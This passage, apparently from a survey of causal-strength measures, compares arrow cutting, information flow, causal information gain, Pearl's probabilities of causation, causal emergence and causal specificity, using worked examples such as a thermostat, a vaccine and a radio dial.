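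- P3, the quantitative Markov condition: $C_{X\to Y}\ge I(X;Y\mid PA_Y^X)$, where $PA_Y^X$ means the direct causes of $Y$ other than $X$. Once those are known, only the arrow can make $X$ and $Y$ depend on each other, so its strength should be at least as great as the dependence it creates.
- P4, heredity: if $S\subset T$ and $C_T=0$, then $C_S=0$. If an analyst can delete a whole set of arrows without loss, deleting some of them should also be harmless.

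Information flow can violate P0 and P3. Suppose half the days are cold and the thermostat makes a mistake on one day in ten. The room is comfortable half the time whether the heater is set on or off, so the flow from heater to comfort is zero. Yet among days with the same weather, the heater's state determines comfort, and the conditional mutual information between the two, given the weather, is 0.47 bits.

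Imposing the weather causes a different problem, because the flow then depends on whether the weather controls the heater or the heater controls the weather. With a perfect thermostat and cold weather on nine days in ten, the flow is zero. If the heater controlled the weather and the joint distribution stayed the same, the flow would be 0.47 bits. Under P2, the direction of the link between the two causes shouldn't affect the strength of the arrow from either one to comfort.

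### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues treat each arrow in a causal graph as a wire that carries the value of one variable to the mechanism of another. They measure the arrow's strength by how much cutting the wire changes the joint distribution of the variables.

Start from the actual joint distribution, which is $P(x,z)\,P(y\mid x,z)$. Cut the wire from $X$ to $Y$. The mechanism for $Y$ still needs an input, so feed the open end with an independent value $x'$, drawn from the usual frequencies $P(x')$. The chance of each outcome then depends only on the weather:

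$$P_{\text{cut}}(y\mid z)=\sum_{x'}P(y\mid x',z)\,P(x').$$

The heater itself still follows the weather, because the cut affects only what reaches the room. The altered joint distribution is therefore $P(x,z)\,P_{\text{cut}}(y\mid z)$. Finally, take the relative entropy between the actual and altered distributions. The factor $P(x,z)$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

$$C_{X\to Y}=\sum_{x,y,z}P(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}P(y\mid x',z)\,P(x')}.$$

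If nine days in ten are cold, the altered room is comfortable on 90% of cold days and 10% of mild days. The actual room is always comfortable, so the strength is $0.9\log_2(1/0.9)+0.1\log_2(1/0.1)\approx 0.47$ bits.

The replacement values come from $P(x')$ because someone who could see only the wire would know how often it carries each value but not the weather at the time. Values drawn from $P(x'\mid z)$ would be "on" every cold day and "off" every mild day, so cutting the thermostat's wire would change nothing.

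An analyst who knows the equations can shuffle a log's heater values among the days, recalculate comfort, and compare the new records with the originals. The analyst needs the equations because shuffling can produce combinations of causes that never occur. Janzing and colleagues assume that the mechanism is known even for these combinations, and they admit that observational data can't supply that knowledge.

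If an analyst cuts several wires, each open end gets its own independent values. An earlier method, source exclusion, kept the dependence between the open ends. Suppose an analyst cuts the wires from the heater and the weather to comfort, then feeds the open ends matching pairs from the log. The inputs still always match, so the room is always comfortable and the two arrows together have zero strength. But each arrow alone has a strength of 0.47 bits, which violates P4. Feeding matched values can also leave variables dependent after the arrows connecting them are cut, as happens when both links in a chain $X\to Y\to Z$ are cut.

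### Ignoring an arrow and cutting it

For an outcome with two direct causes, Janzing and colleagues split the strength into two parts:

$$C_{X\to Y}=I(X;Y\mid Z)+D\big(P(Y\mid Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}(Y\mid Z)\big).$$

The first term is the error from ignoring the arrow and predicting $Y$ from $Z$ alone in the undisturbed world. The second is a correction for the further change that cutting the arrow causes. It is zero if $X$ and $Z$ are independent.

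If the weather is cold half the time, the first term shrinks and the correction grows as the controller gets better. With a coin controlling the heater, the first term is 1 bit and the correction is 0. With a thermostat that is right on nine days in ten, they are 0.47 and 0.53 bits, and with a perfect thermostat they are 0 and 1. The strength of the arrow is 1 bit in every case because it measures how much the room depends on the heater. It doesn't measure how well the heater is controlled, so it can't help a household choose between a thermostat and a coin.

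Janzing and colleagues illustrate cutting with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the infection records when people choose whether to get vaccinated and the records when doses are given out at random.

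In an invented example, half the population is old, and 80% of old people and 20% of young people get vaccinated. Without the vaccine, everyone has a 20% chance of infection. The vaccine lowers this to 15% for the old and 2% for the young, so there are 162 infections per 1,000 people. Redistributing the doses at random would reduce this to about 143, because more would go to the young, while abolishing the vaccine would raise it to 200. The strength of the arrow from vaccination to infection is 0.03 bits. Relative entropy doesn't indicate direction, so this figure doesn't show that redistribution lowers infections, and it doesn't estimate how many infections the vaccine prevents.

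### The thermostat under four measures

For the perfect thermostat, the measures give these results in bits:

| Measure | Cold on 90% of days | Cold on 50% of days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information between heater and comfort | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow from heater to comfort | 0.21 | 0 |
| Information flow with the weather imposed | 0 | 0 |
| Strength of the arrow from heater to comfort | 0.47 | 1 |

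Mutual information is zero, as before, because comfort never varies.

To measure information flow, somebody sets the heater at random, with each setting as frequent as usual. In the first column, the overall chance of comfort is then 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the setting changes the chance to 0.9 or 0.1, and either one leaves 0.47 bits, so the information flow is the difference, 0.21 bits. In the second column, the chance of comfort is 0.5 under either setting, so the information flow is 0 bits. Like the average causal effect, it misses the heater's influence here.

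Imposing the weather doesn't solve the problem. Once the weather is fixed, the thermostat's rule fixes the heater too. The formula varies the heater only as much as the rule allows, so the heater doesn't vary and the information flow is zero, even though the heater matters on both cold and mild days.

Arrow cutting breaks the match between heater and weather but still tracks the weather, so the effects on cold and mild days can't cancel. The earlier comparison of comfort alone gave only 0.29 bits for random switching at the usual frequency. The joint distribution gives 0.47 bits because it also shows that discomfort would be concentrated on particular days, with mild days uncomfortable nine times in ten. In the second column, the cut leaves an even chance of comfort on every kind of day, and the strength is one bit.

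### How much the postulates decide

Janzing and colleagues prove that arrow cutting satisfies all five postulates, but so does another measure their paper defines, the "observed influence" of a set of arrows. For the heater's arrow, this is the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y\mid Z)$. If observed influence is zero, the data fit the graph without the arrows, as P0 requires. It equals mutual information in the two-variable graph (P1), uses only the permitted distributions (P2) and meets P3 exactly. Removing arrows from the set never increases it, which is enough for P4. Yet it gives the heater's arrow 0 bits, while arrow cutting gives 0.47.

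Arrow cutting is preferable because it meets a requirement that isn't among the axioms, that a tiny change in a mechanism shouldn't make the strength jump. Suppose nine days in ten are cold, a heater copies the weather perfectly, and an outcome copies the heater and depends on nothing else. P1 and P2 then fix the strength of the arrow from heater to outcome at 0.47 bits. If the weather also affects the outcome directly, however slightly, the conditional mutual information falls from 0.47 to 0, because it now conditions on the weather, which reveals the heater's state. The arrow-cutting measure stays close to 0.47. Janzing and colleagues use a similar, convincing case to reject conditional mutual information.

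They don't claim that every reasonable measure should satisfy the postulates, and they say the right measure may depend heavily on its purpose.

### Which question does the measure answer?

Schamberg and colleagues object that neither information flow nor arrow strength answers a clear causal question. An average effect can answer how much a woman's risk of thrombosis would change if she started taking the pill, but they can find no equally concise question for either of the other measures.

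I think this is half right for arrow strength. In the vaccine example, arrow strength measures how far the records would shift if someone redistributed the doses at random. That is a clear question, but few people have reason to ask it. A health minister wants to know how many infections the vaccine prevents, and can't work that out from an arrow strength of 0.03 bits.

Schamberg and colleagues' second objection is that a set of arrows can have positive strength when the total effect is zero. In the pill example, the direct and indirect effects cancel, so the pill doesn't change the overall rate of thrombosis. The arrows together still have positive strength, because P4 allows a set zero strength only if every arrow in it has zero strength. The two results are consistent, because cutting all the arrows changes which women become pregnant and which get blood clots, even if the number of clots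 stays the same. But nobody should report the strength of a set of arrows as the total effect of one variable on another. Schamberg and colleagues accept that their criticisms come from setting up the problem differently.

### Strengths that don't add up

The strength of a set of arrows can exceed the sum of the strengths of its individual arrows. Janzing and colleagues give the example of an error-correcting code, in which an encoder sends several copies of a random bit and a decoder outputs the majority value. With three copies, cutting any one arrow to the decoder changes nothing because the other two copies still form a majority, so each arrow has a strength of zero. Any two arrows together have a strength of 0.42 bits, and all three have a strength of 1 bit. P4 permits this because it requires only that if a whole set has zero strength, its parts do too. An analyst who deleted every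 arrow of zero strength would delete all three and disconnect the decoder.

Cutting two arrows can also have less effect than cutting one. In the thermostat's graph, the arrows from heater and weather to comfort each have a strength of 0.47 bits, but their joint strength is only 0.29 bits. When both arrows are cut and fed random values, the room is comfortable 82% of the time, whatever the weather. In relative entropy, this is closer to constant comfort than the result of cutting one arrow. Janzing and colleagues give a similar counterexample, which they credit to Bastian Steudel. Strengths add up when the arrows lead to different variables, so if one random bit is copied to ten places, the arrows have a total strength of 10 bits.

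Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, wanted contributions that sum to a fixed total. Ordinary mutual information already obeys a chain rule:

$$I(X,Z;Y)=I(X;Y)+I(Z;Y\mid X).$$

The rule can assign causal strength to the wrong variable. Suppose $Y$ copies $Z$ and is not affected by $X$, but $X$ and $Z$ are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The rule then assigns 1 bit to $X$ and 0 bits to $Z$. Ay attributes this to a "ghost channel", an apparent link from $X$ to $Y$ that exists only because $Z$ can be inferred from $X$.

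He fixes this by grouping values of $X$ that have the same effect in the mechanism for $Y$, whatever $Z$ is, and conditioning only on the group. Here the mechanism does not depend on $X$, so all values of $X$ fall into one group, and knowing the group reveals nothing about $Z$. $X$'s contribution becomes 0 and $Z$'s becomes 1 bit, with the total unchanged. The same correction gives the right answer for the series that copy each other.

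Any measure that divides the observed mutual information into non-negative contributions will miss the influence of a perfect thermostat. The thermostat keeps comfort constant, so the heater and the weather together give zero bits of information about comfort, and non-negative contributions that sum to zero must all be zero. Analysts therefore have to choose between a measure that satisfies the chain rule and one that detects the influence of a perfect controller.

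### Control as a reduction in uncertainty

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, study a measure of how much control one variable gives over another. Causal entropy is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after somebody sets $X$ to a known value, with the values drawn from a distribution that the analyst chooses. Causal information gain is the reduction from the original uncertainty:

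$$I_c = H(Y)-\sum_x p'(x)\,H(Y\mid do(X=x)),$$

where $p'(x)$ is the chosen distribution.

Simoes and colleagues show that this gain obeys its own chain rule and, to their surprise, can be negative. In the thermostat example, comfort starts with no uncertainty. Setting the heater to either position raises the uncertainty to 0.47 bits if nine days in ten are cold, and to 1 bit if half are, so the gain is −0.47 or −1 bit.

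The gain is negative because holding the heater in one position disables the thermostat, so whether the room is comfortable then depends on the weather. Information flow for the same intervention is 0.21 bits because it is measured from the 0.68 bits of uncertainty in a room with random heating. Causal information gain is measured from the undisturbed room, so it also counts the uncertainty added by disabling the thermostat. A negative number is awkward as a measure of how much the heater matters, but it could be quite useful as a warning that something else is already using the variable to control the outcome.

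### Recent work

Arrow cutting is still in use. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) applies it to models of social survey data, calculating an arrow's strength in each of many candidate models and taking a weighted average.

*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) uses a framework with different axioms, which describe interventions themselves. One requires that intervening on nothing leaves the observed probabilities unchanged. The other requires that a variable set by an intervention has the value it was set to. The paper defines effects for single events, such as "this text is about politics". This suits images and language models, where an individual pixel or word fragment has little meaning.

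In their example, a traveller has a 0.625% chance of having to pay 1,000 Swiss francs after an accident. Forcing the traveller to buy insurance reduces this chance to 0, and forbidding the purchase raises it to 1.5%, so both interventions have an effect. Park and Zhou compare each intervention with the undisturbed world rather than with another intervention. This solves the thermostat problem in which the weather is cold half the time. Fixing the heater at either of its two settings gives the same level of comfort, but that level is far below the 100% the thermostat achieves.

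*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) makes the bolder claim that two quantities, sufficiency and necessity, provide an axiomatic foundation for any measure of causation. By design, it does not use the observed frequencies of the causes, which conflicts with P1. The two approaches differ most when a cause never varies. In a town where every day is cold, the thermostat always keeps the heater on, so its arrow has a strength of zero under the observed frequencies. If the analyst gives "on" and "off" equal probability instead, the strength is 1 bit.

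## Necessity and sufficiency as parts of a cause's strength

A cause is sufficient for an effect to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect fails to occur without it. Many measures of causal strength combine two probabilities that reflect these two properties:

$$p = P(E\mid do(C)), \qquad q = P(E\mid do(\text{not } C)).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of the effect $E$ when someone brings about the cause $C$, and $q$ is the chance of $E$ when someone prevents $C$.

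### Different ways to combine two probabilities

Suppose three seed treatments, each for a different plant, raise the chance of germination from 1% to 10%, from 30% to 80% and from 90% to 99%. The table compares them using formulas associated with the philosophers Ellery Eells and David Lewis, the psychologist Patricia Cheng and the statistician I. J. Good.

| Measure | Formula | 1% to 10% | 30% to 80% | 90% to 99% |
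| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eells | $p-q$ | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Lewis | $p/q$ | 10 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Cheng | $(p-q)/(1-q)$ | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Good | $\ln\big((1-q)/(1-p)\big)$ | 0.10 | 1.25 | 2.30 |

Each treatment is the strongest under at least one measure. Eells's difference, the average causal effect for a yes-or-no outcome, matters most to a gardener. The middle treatment produces 50 extra seedlings per 100 seeds, while each of the others produces 9. Lewis's ratio is highest for the treatment that multiplies germination tenfold. Cheng's measure gives the share of failing seeds that a treatment would rescue, provided it never harms a seed.

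Cheng's and Good's measures always rank causes in the same order, because Cheng's equals $1-e^{-g}$, where $g$ is Good's. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, credits Branden Fitelson and Christopher Hitchcock with noticing this in their survey of such measures. They also proposed measuring how strongly something prevents an effect by how strongly it causes the effect's absence. Under that proposal, Eells's difference only changes sign, but Lewis's ratio can give a very different impression. The last treatment multiplies germination by only 1.1, but it cuts failures from 10% to 1%.

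### Sprenger's case for the plain difference

Sprenger argues that $p-q$ should be the default measure. He assumes that causal strength depends only on $p$ and $q$, and that it never falls as $p$ rises and never rises as $q$ rises. Each of his three separate arguments adds a further condition to this assumption.

One condition, separability, applies when the effect is widened to include another outcome that can't occur together with it. The cause's strength should rise if the cause makes the added outcome more likely, fall if it makes that outcome less likely, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose extra assignments raise the chance of passing an exam with honours from 10% to 20%, and of an ordinary pass from 50% to 60%. Lewis's ratio falls from 2 for honours to 1.33 for passing at all, even though the assignments also make an ordinary pass more likely. The difference in probability rises from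 0.1 to 0.2, as separability requires. Sprenger proves that only a difference between two probabilities satisfies this condition.

That result leaves open what to subtract. Patrick Suppes, another philosopher, subtracted the overall probability of the effect instead of $q$. Sprenger objects that this makes a cause's strength depend on how common the cause is. In a drug trial with 100 treated patients and 50 controls, Suppes's measure can't exceed 1/3, but it can reach 2/3 if the group sizes are swapped, even though swapping them shouldn't change the drug's strength.

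Another condition is that if $C$ affects $E$ only through $X$, the strength of the whole chain should be the product of the strengths of its two links. Sprenger reasons that the order of the links shouldn't matter, that a chain shouldn't be stronger than its weakest link, and that a perfect link shouldn't weaken it. He admits that multiplication may not be the only rule with these properties, but it is the simplest, and it matches how effects combine in linear models. Only $p-q$, or a measure that always ranks causes in the same order as $p-q$, can satisfy this condition.

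For example, suppose $C$ raises the chance of $X$ from 0.3 to 0.8, and $X$ raises the chance of $E$ from 0.2 to 0.6. The differences are 0.5 and 0.4, and the difference for the whole chain is 0.2. Swapping the two links leaves the chain's difference at 0.2 but changes Lewis's ratio from 1.63 to 1.5.

Sprenger's remaining argument is against measuring causal strength as a ratio. Rain in New York increases umbrella sales there, but doesn't affect whether Barcelona wins its next Champions League match. The rain should be a weaker cause of "umbrella sales and a Barcelona win" than of umbrella sales alone. But Lewis's ratio is the same for both, because the chance of a Barcelona win multiplies both $p$ and $q$ and cancels out. Similarly, a painkiller that did nothing for cholesterol would score as high for "relieving headache and lowering cholesterol" as for relieving headache alone.

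The argument against ratios doesn't apply to Cheng's original formula, as Sprenger's own comparison shows, although he treats the formula as a relative of the faulty measures. So the case against the formula rests on separability and multiplication. Separability is reasonable for someone counting students or seedlings, whose numbers can be added, but it comes close to assuming that causal strengths should add. Anyone who rejects separability still has to answer the argument from multiplication, which independently supports $p-q$.

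Sprenger limits his claim to causal strength in the sense of making a difference. In this sense, poisoned wine that kills a king has a strength of about 0 when a reliable second assassin would have shot him if he hadn't drunk it.

### Pearl's three probabilities

The difference $p-q$ describes a population of seeds or days. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* defines three quantities that depend on what would happen to each individual. Let $Y_1$ be the outcome an individual would have with the cause ($X=1$), and $Y_0$ the outcome without it ($X=0$).

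- The probability of necessity, $PN = P(Y_0=0\mid X=1, Y=1)$, is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Courts need this when they decide whether a defendant's action caused a particular injury.
- The probability of sufficiency, $PS = P(Y_1=1\mid X=0, Y=0)$, is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. It is useful for judging how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people.
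- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, $PNS = P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0)$, is the chance that the effect would occur with the cause and not without it.

Pearl argues that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency. Without oxygen there would have been no fire, but nobody explains a fire by saying the room contained oxygen. Suppose a fire requires oxygen and a lit match, oxygen is present 99% of the time, and somebody independently lights a match 1% of the time. Both have a probability of necessity of 1, but the match has a probability of sufficiency of 0.99 and oxygen has one of 0.01.

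If the thermostat is in a place where half the days are cold, the weather is cold whenever the heater is on and the room is comfortable. On those days the room would have been uncomfortable with the heater off, so the heater's probability of necessity is 1. But its average causal effect is 0, as before.

The two results are consistent because the average effect subtracts the cases where the cause prevents the effect (here, mild days) from those where it produces it (cold days):

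$$p-q = P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0) - P(Y_1=0, Y_0=1) = 0.5-0.5 = 0.$$

The probability of sufficiency is undefined, because the thermostat never leaves the heater off in an uncomfortable room.

### Why data usually give only a range

As the case of Ted, the asbestos worker, showed, even perfect statistics about a group can leave the probability of necessity uncertain, because nobody can observe the same individual both with and without the cause. If nothing else influences both cause and effect, Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the data place the probability of necessity and sufficiency between

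$$\max(0,\,p-q)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(p,\,1-q).$$

If a coin controls the heater and half the days are cold, this range runs from 0 to 0.5.

Under the same condition, the probability of necessity is at least $1-q/p$. Courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk before holding someone responsible, and doubling guarantees a probability of at least 0.5. But Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative, because the true probability can be higher than the minimum. Ted's risk ratio was only 1.83, but his probability of necessity could still have been well above 0.5.

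The probabilities become exact if the cause never prevents the effect in any individual, an assumption called monotonicity. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is then Eells's $p-q$, the probability of sufficiency is Cheng's formula, and the probability of necessity is $(p-q)/p$, which is Lewis's ratio on another scale. The assumption is false for the coin-controlled heater, where $(p-q)/p$ gives a probability of necessity of 0 but the true value is 1.

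Combining an experiment with ordinary records can narrow the range without assuming monotonicity. Tian and Pearl prove that

$$PN \ge \frac{P(Y=1)-P(Y=1\mid do(X=0))}{P(X=1,Y=1)}.$$

In a log of the working thermostat, every day is comfortable and the heater is on half the time. When somebody forces the heater off in an experiment, only half of all days are comfortable. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is therefore $(1-0.5)/0.5=1$, so the heater was necessary on every day it was on. The investigator can establish this without recording the weather, but needs both the log and the experiment, because neither alone constrains the probability of necessity here.

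### More than two outcomes, and root causes

Many causes and effects have more than two values. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) derives narrower ranges for such cases by using other variables in the causal graph. In its invented study of 900 people, a company claims that its drug prevents diabetes. The question is how many people would stay free of diabetes if they took the drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it.

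In the whole population, each of these three outcomes is more likely than not under its own level of use, so the drug looks effective. If family history is ignored, the share of people who show the full pattern could be anywhere from 0% to 55.1%. Taking family history into account lowers the upper limit to 3.3%, because the full pattern can't be more common than its rarest part, and in each family-history group one of the three outcomes occurs in only one person in 30. For example, among people with no family history, only one in 30 would develop diabetes without the drug.

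These ranges still don't show where a chain of causes began. *Probability of Root Cause* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that measures like the probability of necessity favour causes close to the outcome. If an unhealthy diet raises blood pressure only by causing heart disease, the diet's effect on blood pressure can't be larger than that of the heart disease under standard assumptions. But a doctor who treats the heart disease and ignores the diet may see the problem return.

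Lu and colleagues call something a root cause of an individual's outcome if changing it would change the outcome and nothing else affects the outcome through it. For a patient with an unhealthy diet, heart disease and high blood pressure, the diet is the root cause of the high blood pressure if it led to the heart disease that raised the blood pressure. If the heart disease would have developed on any diet, the heart disease is the root cause instead. Nobody can observe which case applies, so they calculate the probability that each candidate is the root cause, given the evidence.

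The thermostat example shows why simply tracing causes backwards doesn't work. On a cold day, the weather turns the heater on and the heater makes the room comfortable. The weather fails the first condition because the room would still be comfortable if the weather changed. The heater fails the second because the weather affects comfort through it. Only the weather and the heater together count as a root cause.

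### Are all measures built from the same parts?

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, argue that most measures of causation are built from two "causal primitives", sufficiency and necessity, which they define as $p$ and $1-q$. (Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are different quantities.) Eells's measure is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Dividing that by necessity gives Cheng's measure, and dividing it by sufficiency gives a rescaled version of Lewis's.

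They examined about a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found necessity and sufficiency, or generalisations of them, in all but one. The exception measures how much flipping one bit of a system's state changes the system.

Comolatti and Hoel take this agreement as evidence that the measures capture something objective about causation. The algebra is correct, but it supports less than they claim. Any formula that uses only $p$ and $q$ can be rewritten in terms of $p$ and $1-q$, so it is not surprising that the primitives appear in these measures. Measures that share the same primitives can still disagree about which cause is stronger, as the seed treatments show.

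### Comparing scales of description

Hoel uses necessity and sufficiency to ask whether a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than a detailed one, a phenomenon he calls causal emergence. For example, a thermostat reads 20°C because of the room's temperature. The exact arrangement of air molecules isn't necessary for that reading, because many other arrangements would have produced it.

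In a simple model with eight states, Comolatti and Hoel found cases of causal emergence with every measure they tested. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) also describes emergence as widespread whichever measure one uses. But emergence can't occur if each detailed state leads with certainty to a different next state, because a coarser description can't improve on that.

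*Causal Emergence 2.0* scores each scale by adding sufficiency and necessity, averaged over the system's transitions, and subtracting 1. A version based on information theory uses determinism, which is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy, which is high when many states lead to the same few successors:

$$\text{score} = \text{determinism}-\text{degeneracy} = \frac{I(\text{state};\,\text{next state})}{\log_2 n},$$

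where $n$ is the number of states. The score is the share of the largest possible mutual information that the system achieves.

In one example with eight states, four have the same probabilities as each other of leading to each next state, so knowing which of the four the system is in doesn't help predict what comes next. The detailed description scores 0.66, because a state gives 2 bits of information about its successor out of a possible 3. Merging the four into one leaves five states, each with a certain and unique successor, and raises the score to 1.

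Hoel builds such groups one step at a time and credits each scale with the increase it adds. He uses the entropy of those increases to measure how widely a system's causal workings are spread across scales. One system with structure at intermediate scales has an entropy of 2.07 bits, while a similar system without that structure has 1.67 bits.

The results depend on dividing by $\log_2 n$. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within a group but never leaves it. The current state gives 1 bit of information about the next, whether the description uses all eight states or only the two groups, so there is no emergence under Hoel's earlier theory, which counted bits. The new score rises from 0.33 to 1 when the states are grouped, because the possible maximum falls from 3 bits to 1. Hoel considers the new result more sensible, but the coarse description doesn't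 give any more information about the future.

### Which interventions to count

Critics of the earlier theory objected that its interventions set every state with equal probability, and that different probabilities might give a different result. Measuring necessity raises the same problem, because the probability of an effect without its cause depends on what happens in place of the cause.

Comolatti and Hoel illustrate this with a plant that dies because a friend forgot to water it, though the Queen of England could have watered it too. If the Queen is as likely as not to water the plant when the friend doesn't, the friend's watering has a necessity of only 0.5 for the plant's survival. If the chance that she waters it is one in a million, the necessity is almost 1.

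They consider three ways to choose the probabilities. With equal probabilities, the Queen counts the same as any neighbour. With observed frequencies, a light switch's power over a bulb depends on how often people use it. The third option, which they prefer for their main results, considers only states similar to the actual one. They reply to the critics that under all three choices the measures behave similarly and emergence generally appears.

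*Causal Emergence 2.0* still recommends equal probabilities at each scale, but reports emergence in one example even with observed frequencies at both scales. This is a fair reply to the objection that emergence exists only because of equal probabilities, but it doesn't show that the *amount* of emergence is independent of the choice of probabilities.

In the example that rises from 0.66 to 1, the four similar states receive half of the interventions in the detailed description, but only a fifth once they are merged into one of five states. Hoel defends such changes by arguing that nobody weights a switch and a bulb by the number of atoms in each. If the merged state still received half of the interventions, the coarse description would score 0.86 instead of 1, and the increase would shrink from about 0.33 to 0.19. A state would give 2 bits about its successor at both scales, so the whole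 increase would come from dividing by $\log_2 5$ instead of $\log_2 8$.

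## Fine-grained control: causal specificity and channel capacity

Necessity and sufficiency suit causes that either happen or don't. Many causes have a range of settings, and then it also matters how finely those settings control the effect. A radio, for example, has an on-off switch and a tuning dial. Nobody hears the news unless the switch is on and the dial is in the right place, so both are necessary. But the switch only determines whether a programme plays, while the dial determines which one. Philosophers say that the dial has greater causal specificity, meaning that its settings map more finely to different states of the effect.

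### Influence, actual differences and specificity

In 2000 David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if changing when, how or whether the first happened would have changed when, how or whether the second did. He called this relation influence and used it to define causation. Weber explains in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that James Woodward later used the same idea to compare things that already count as causes. For Woodward (2010), a cause is specific if it has many settings, each setting reliably leads to one state of the effect, few settings lead to the same state, and most states of the effect can be produced by some setting.

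Kenneth Waters (2007) added the requirement that a variable actually differ between the cases being compared. Suppose every house on a street has electricity and every radio is on, but the neighbours listen to different stations. The dial position explains why one house has news and the next has jazz. Waters calls such a variable an actual difference maker. Electricity is not one because all the houses have it, although every radio would go silent without it. The requirement also excludes roofs and suns, which get credit when an analyst imagines the world without them.

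Woodward also described two other properties of causal relationships, stability and proportionality. A relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. A bullet through the heart kills in almost any circumstances, so its effect is very stable, but it isn't specific because it has only one result. The dial is specific but less stable, because turning it does nothing when the power is off. Proportionality concerns whether a description of the cause contains the right amount of detail.

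### Specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned specificity into a number. Their measure is the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect:

$$I(\hat{C};E)=H(E)-H(E\mid\hat{C}).$$

The hat on $C$ means someone sets the cause from outside. The calculation is the same as for information flow, except that the analyst may choose how often each setting occurs.

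If a switch is equally likely to be on or off, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the radio will play. Knowing the switch's position removes that uncertainty, so the switch has a specificity of 1 bit. A noiseless dial with sixteen positions, each tuned to a different station, has a specificity of $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits if every position is equally likely.

Those figures depend on the probability assigned to each setting. If a household keeps the dial on its favourite station 85% of the time and on each of the other fifteen 1% of the time, the figure drops from 4 bits to 1.2. If nobody moves the dial, the figure is zero. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity isn't well defined unless each setting has a specified probability.

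An analyst can weight the settings equally or by their actual frequencies, as in the debate over causal emergence. The analyst can also choose the weights that maximize mutual information, and this maximum is the channel capacity.

Equal weights give the channel capacity for the sixteen-station dial, but not for every dial. Suppose nine of the sixteen positions receive the same powerful station and the other seven each receive a different station. With equal weights on the positions, the powerful station comes up more than half the time, and the specificity is 2.22 bits. Choosing each of the eight stations equally often would raise it to 3 bits, the most this dial allows.

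Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information at the usual frequencies as factual influence and channel capacity as potential influence. Capacity also depends on settings that rarely or never occur, so it is hard to estimate from records. For example, if a household has never tuned to the ninth position, its records contain no data on what it would hear there.

The background matters too. In this table, the dial is equally likely to be in any of its sixteen positions, and the effect is either silence or one of the sixteen stations.

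| How often the radio is on | Specificity of the switch (bits) | Specificity of the dial (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0 | 4 |
| Half the time | 1 | 2 |
| A tenth of the time | 0.47 | 0.4 |

When the radio is on half the time, the uncertainty about its output is 3 bits. Whether it plays contributes 1 bit, and the station contributes an average of 2 bits, since it adds 4 bits in the half of cases when the radio plays. Knowing the dial's position leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because the radio may still be silent, so the dial accounts for 2 bits. When the radio is rarely on, the switch accounts for slightly more of the uncertainty than the dial does. People who say that dials are more specific than switches are probably assuming that the radio is on.

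### One cause, one effect

Woodward also used "specificity" for a different idea, in which each cause has a single effect and each effect a single cause. Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, shows that a measure of this proposed by Bourrat, another philosopher of biology, amounts to dividing the mutual information by the joint entropy of cause and effect:

$$\frac{I(\hat{C};E)}{H(\hat{C},E)}.$$

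The ratio is 1 if every setting has its own effect. It falls if several settings share an effect, or if one setting can lead to different effects. The sixteen-station dial scores 1, but so does a two-position switch considered by itself, because the ratio doesn't depend on how many settings there are.

The genetic code shows how the two kinds of specificity can differ. Three letters of DNA can form 64 combinations, which encode 20 amino acids and a stop signal. If all 64 are equally likely, choosing one carries 6 bits but provides only 4.22 bits about the result, a ratio of 0.70, because many combinations have the same result. Calcott thinks both features are important in evolution, because the huge number of sequences provides variation and the lack of a one-to-one mapping makes complex evolutionary change possible. He therefore argues for keeping the two measures separate, which seems right,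 since simply calling a cause "specific" would not show which measure was high.

The same ratio helps define proportionality, which *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) describes as the idea that causes should be commensurate with their effects. Philosophers have found this idea hard to state precisely, and several consider it ill defined, but information theory offers ways to make it precise.

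A standard example is a pigeon that pecks at anything red. Suppose an experimenter shows it sixteen shades equally often, eight of them red.

| Description of the cause | Information about pecking (bits) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of the sixteen shades | 1 | 0.25 |
| Red or not red | 1 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Naming the exact shade adds detail that makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks. "Scarlet or not" is too narrow, because the pigeon also pecks at the other seven reds. "Red or not red" predicts the pecking perfectly without unnecessary detail, so it seems the natural description of the cause.

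### Are genes special?

Much of this work began as an argument about genes. To make a protein, a cell first uses an enzyme called RNA polymerase to copy a gene's DNA into RNA. In animals and plants, other molecules then splice the RNA, cutting out some pieces and joining the rest. The cell reads the result three letters at a time to build the protein. Every step is necessary, yet biologists usually say that the information is in the DNA. Supporters of developmental systems theory object that this privileges genes without justification. They ask for causal parity, meaning that genes should be judged by the same standards as any other cause.

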